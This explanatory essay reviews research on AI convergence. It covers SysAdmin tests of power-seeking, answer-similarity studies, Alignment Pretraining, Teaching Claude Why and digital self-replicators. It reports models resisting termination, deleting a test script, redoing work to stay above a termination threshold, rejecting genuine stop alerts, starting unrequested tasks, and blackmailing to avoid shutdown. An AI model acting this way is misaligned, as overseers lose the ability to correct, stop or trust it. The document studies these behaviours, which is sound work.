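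In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for attempts to gain resources, escape oversight or resist termination beyond what each job required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. After correction for the reviewers' disagreements, the rates ran from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's score came from apparent confusion, because it could see a list of later tasks and began them without being asked. A warning that poor performance would lead to termination did not raise the overall rate. The judge could recognise power-seeking, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power.

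The models had different faults. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with a task. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier work to keep its pass rate above the termination threshold, and gave that as its reason. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard tasks. Opus also rejected 60 to 70 per cent of genuine security alerts telling it to stop, usually because it took them for a trick. Azarm and colleagues counted these rejections separately, as resistance to a change of goal, so the headline rates leave out behaviour that looks much like resisting oversight.

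The rate did not rise steadily with capability in either experiment. In SysAdmin, the larger model had the higher rate in all three same-company pairs (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast). But if size made no difference, all three pairs would still point the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and most of these rates are based on only a few cases. Opus completed the most tasks and had a rate of only 1 per cent. In Instrumental Choices, the larger and smaller Gemini models had nearly the same rate, at 16.7 and 17.3 per cent respectively.

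These results may not carry over to more capable systems with longer projects. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests, and SysAdmin used the same ten tasks in the same order every time. A model with only an hour of work to do, like the robot fetching milk, has little to gain from building a factory. A fairer test of expansion would give a model months to work and a goal that more resources could always help it achieve.

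### Alike answers from shared text

On other measures, models from different companies look similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and examined 25 of the models in detail. To measure similarity, they used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with related meanings. They compared these lists as vectors, where a score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Answers from different models had average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

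Jiang and colleagues also reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, comparing it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from three companies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Rivers appeared in 80 per cent of the answers. The rest were spread across many less common images, including sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers, with no second large group. Answers about time were also among the least varied of those for the twelve topics they tried.

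Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues originally used the similarity between answers to *different* questions as their reference point, and that similarity is naturally very low. Two people who describe an iPhone case will use some of the same words even if they have different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8, the level they treated as the main sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity. Neither team measured how similar human answers would be. A later version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the random pairs of answers to different questions only as a guide to the scale.

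Comparing models' mistakes is cleaner, because two models have to agree whenever both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for models sharing a maker and, where known, an underlying design.

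This is the best evidence here that systems become more alike as they improve, and it fits the earlier argument that better optimisers have less room to differ. But faulty answer keys could produce some of the pattern. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 4 questions, and two strong models both give the true answer to each. Those answers would be counted as shared errors. If both models also fail another 4 questions and agree on a third of those by chance, they would agree on 67 per cent of their recorded errors. Two weaker models that both fail 40 questions besides the 4 faulty ones, with the same rate of chance agreement, would agree on at most 39 per cent.

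A bigger problem for the convergence argument is that the models do not have independent origins. The freight system and the antibiotic system shared no code or data, whereas language models learn from much of the same public writing by broadly similar methods. Some may also learn from text that other models produced, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as one cause of the similarity. Shared training could therefore explain the similarity, and should be ruled out before treating it as evidence that intelligent systems converge.

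Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design, but models from different companies may still have been trained on the same text, and the more accurate ones may have been trained on more of it. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need to train models on sets of text that don't overlap, using different methods, and check whether more capable models were still more alike. Even then, all the text would come from humans, who care about food, money and staying alive.

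Similar behavior among current AI systems is weak evidence of convergence because their training overlaps so much. The same overlap makes differences between them stronger evidence against convergence. If GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved as differently as they did in the budget task despite their shared training, systems with nothing in common could presumably differ more, at least at this level of ability.

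### What training changes

Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about AI, including stories in which machines refuse to be switched off and essays arguing that real AI systems would do the same. A model that tries to avoid shutdown may therefore have inferred that survival is useful, or it may be imitating that writing.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such text matters. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. One option, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, was useful for many goals but *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the model's developers or users intended.

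| Training text | Misaligned choices | On scenarios with no matching training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model was not far from guessing. The extra stories of bad behaviour changed the results little, and not at all on the scenarios without matching documents. Stories of good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of scenarios, and the effect persisted after later training in conversation and safety. When both models were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, 9 per cent of the choices made by the model trained on good behaviour were misaligned, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. These were small models answering multiple-choice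 questions, but the results show that developers can greatly change how often a model picks the power-seeking option with little effect on its abilities. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

Larger models respond to training in a similar way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They gave it fictional dilemmas in which it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting such temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

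Training on conversations in which the AI advised *a person* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on examples that resembled the test and contained about 28 times as much text. In another experiment, training on stories of admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Training on imitations of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after such training, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than some later models.

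Kutasov and colleagues warn that the good behaviour a model learns from training on imitations of a test "might not generalize well" to situations unlike the test. Such training can also make misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. A low misbehaviour score on one test therefore doesn't prove that a model has acquired a general final goal of behaving well.

Rewarding a model on a narrow task can also cause unwanted behaviour in other situations. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or gain at the other's expense. The model learned to exploit its cooperative opponent, and then became more selfish in other tests, including one in which a player decides how to divide a sum of money. If developers everywhere reward their systems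 for profit, those systems might become similarly selfish. The similarity would come from the shared reward, so developers who rewarded something else could get a different result.

### Random programs that learned to copy themselves

Some digital organisms begin as random bytes, so they avoid the problem of shared text. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each. The system had no built-in way to copy programs, but when two programs met, the computer joined them and ran the result, which could overwrite one with a copy of the other. *Computational Life* (2024) had already shown that self-copying programs can arise this way without a set goal, and that several kinds can keep competing for a long time.

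Cicala and colleagues added a reason to compute. They divided the programs among 32 areas, each with its own polynomial to evaluate. A program that gave correct answers was certain to get a chance to interact, while one that failed had only a 30 per cent chance. The researchers also charged successful programs for running time. If a program took *k* steps out of a possible 512, its chance of interacting was

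1 − C × k / 512,

where C sets the size of the penalty. At their usual setting of 0.3, a program that took 64 steps had a 96 per cent chance, and one that took all 512 had 70 per cent.

The first successful copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, the number of polynomials solved fell, because they overwrote programs that could solve them but were worse at copying themselves. Later, a compact copier took over, using a single processor instruction that moves a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic. Compact copiers also took over when there were no polynomials to solve, because they survive mutations better, but the polynomial tasks made this happen much faster.

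The researchers then removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives. Another compact method emerged, a loop that copies one byte at a time. It consistently took over when programs had tasks, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. Raising the penalty for running time had a similar effect on computation, because programs increasingly stopped as soon as they had an answer.

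These runs show convergence of means on a small scale, and in one way they are better evidence of it than anything from language models. Separate populations began with different random bytes and arrived at the same way of copying, even though their areas rewarded different sums. The method they converged on also depended on the machinery, since removing one instruction changed it.

When Cicala and colleagues gave whole populations a single polynomial each, the populations solved only some of the simplest tasks, even though each had 32 times as many programs working on its polynomial as one area in the mixed world. Areas that occasionally exchanged programs did much better, because solutions to easy problems became starting points for hard ones. Lenski's bacteria likewise needed earlier changes before they could make good use of citrate.

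Experiments with 32-byte programs can show that selection produces compact, economical methods even when nothing intends them. They can't show whether an intelligent agent would give up its final goal, because the programs have no beliefs or plans. They do give a simple example of how a goal can take up space needed for copying. Early copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, so arithmetic spread widely only after the copying code had shrunk to a few bytes. Programs that answered correctly then got more interactions, which helped their arithmetic to last. Bytes that neither helped a program spread nor got it more interactions would have had no such protection from mutation. An intelligent machine could protect an unrewarded goal by checking its copies, but these programs couldn't recognize that they had a goal to protect.
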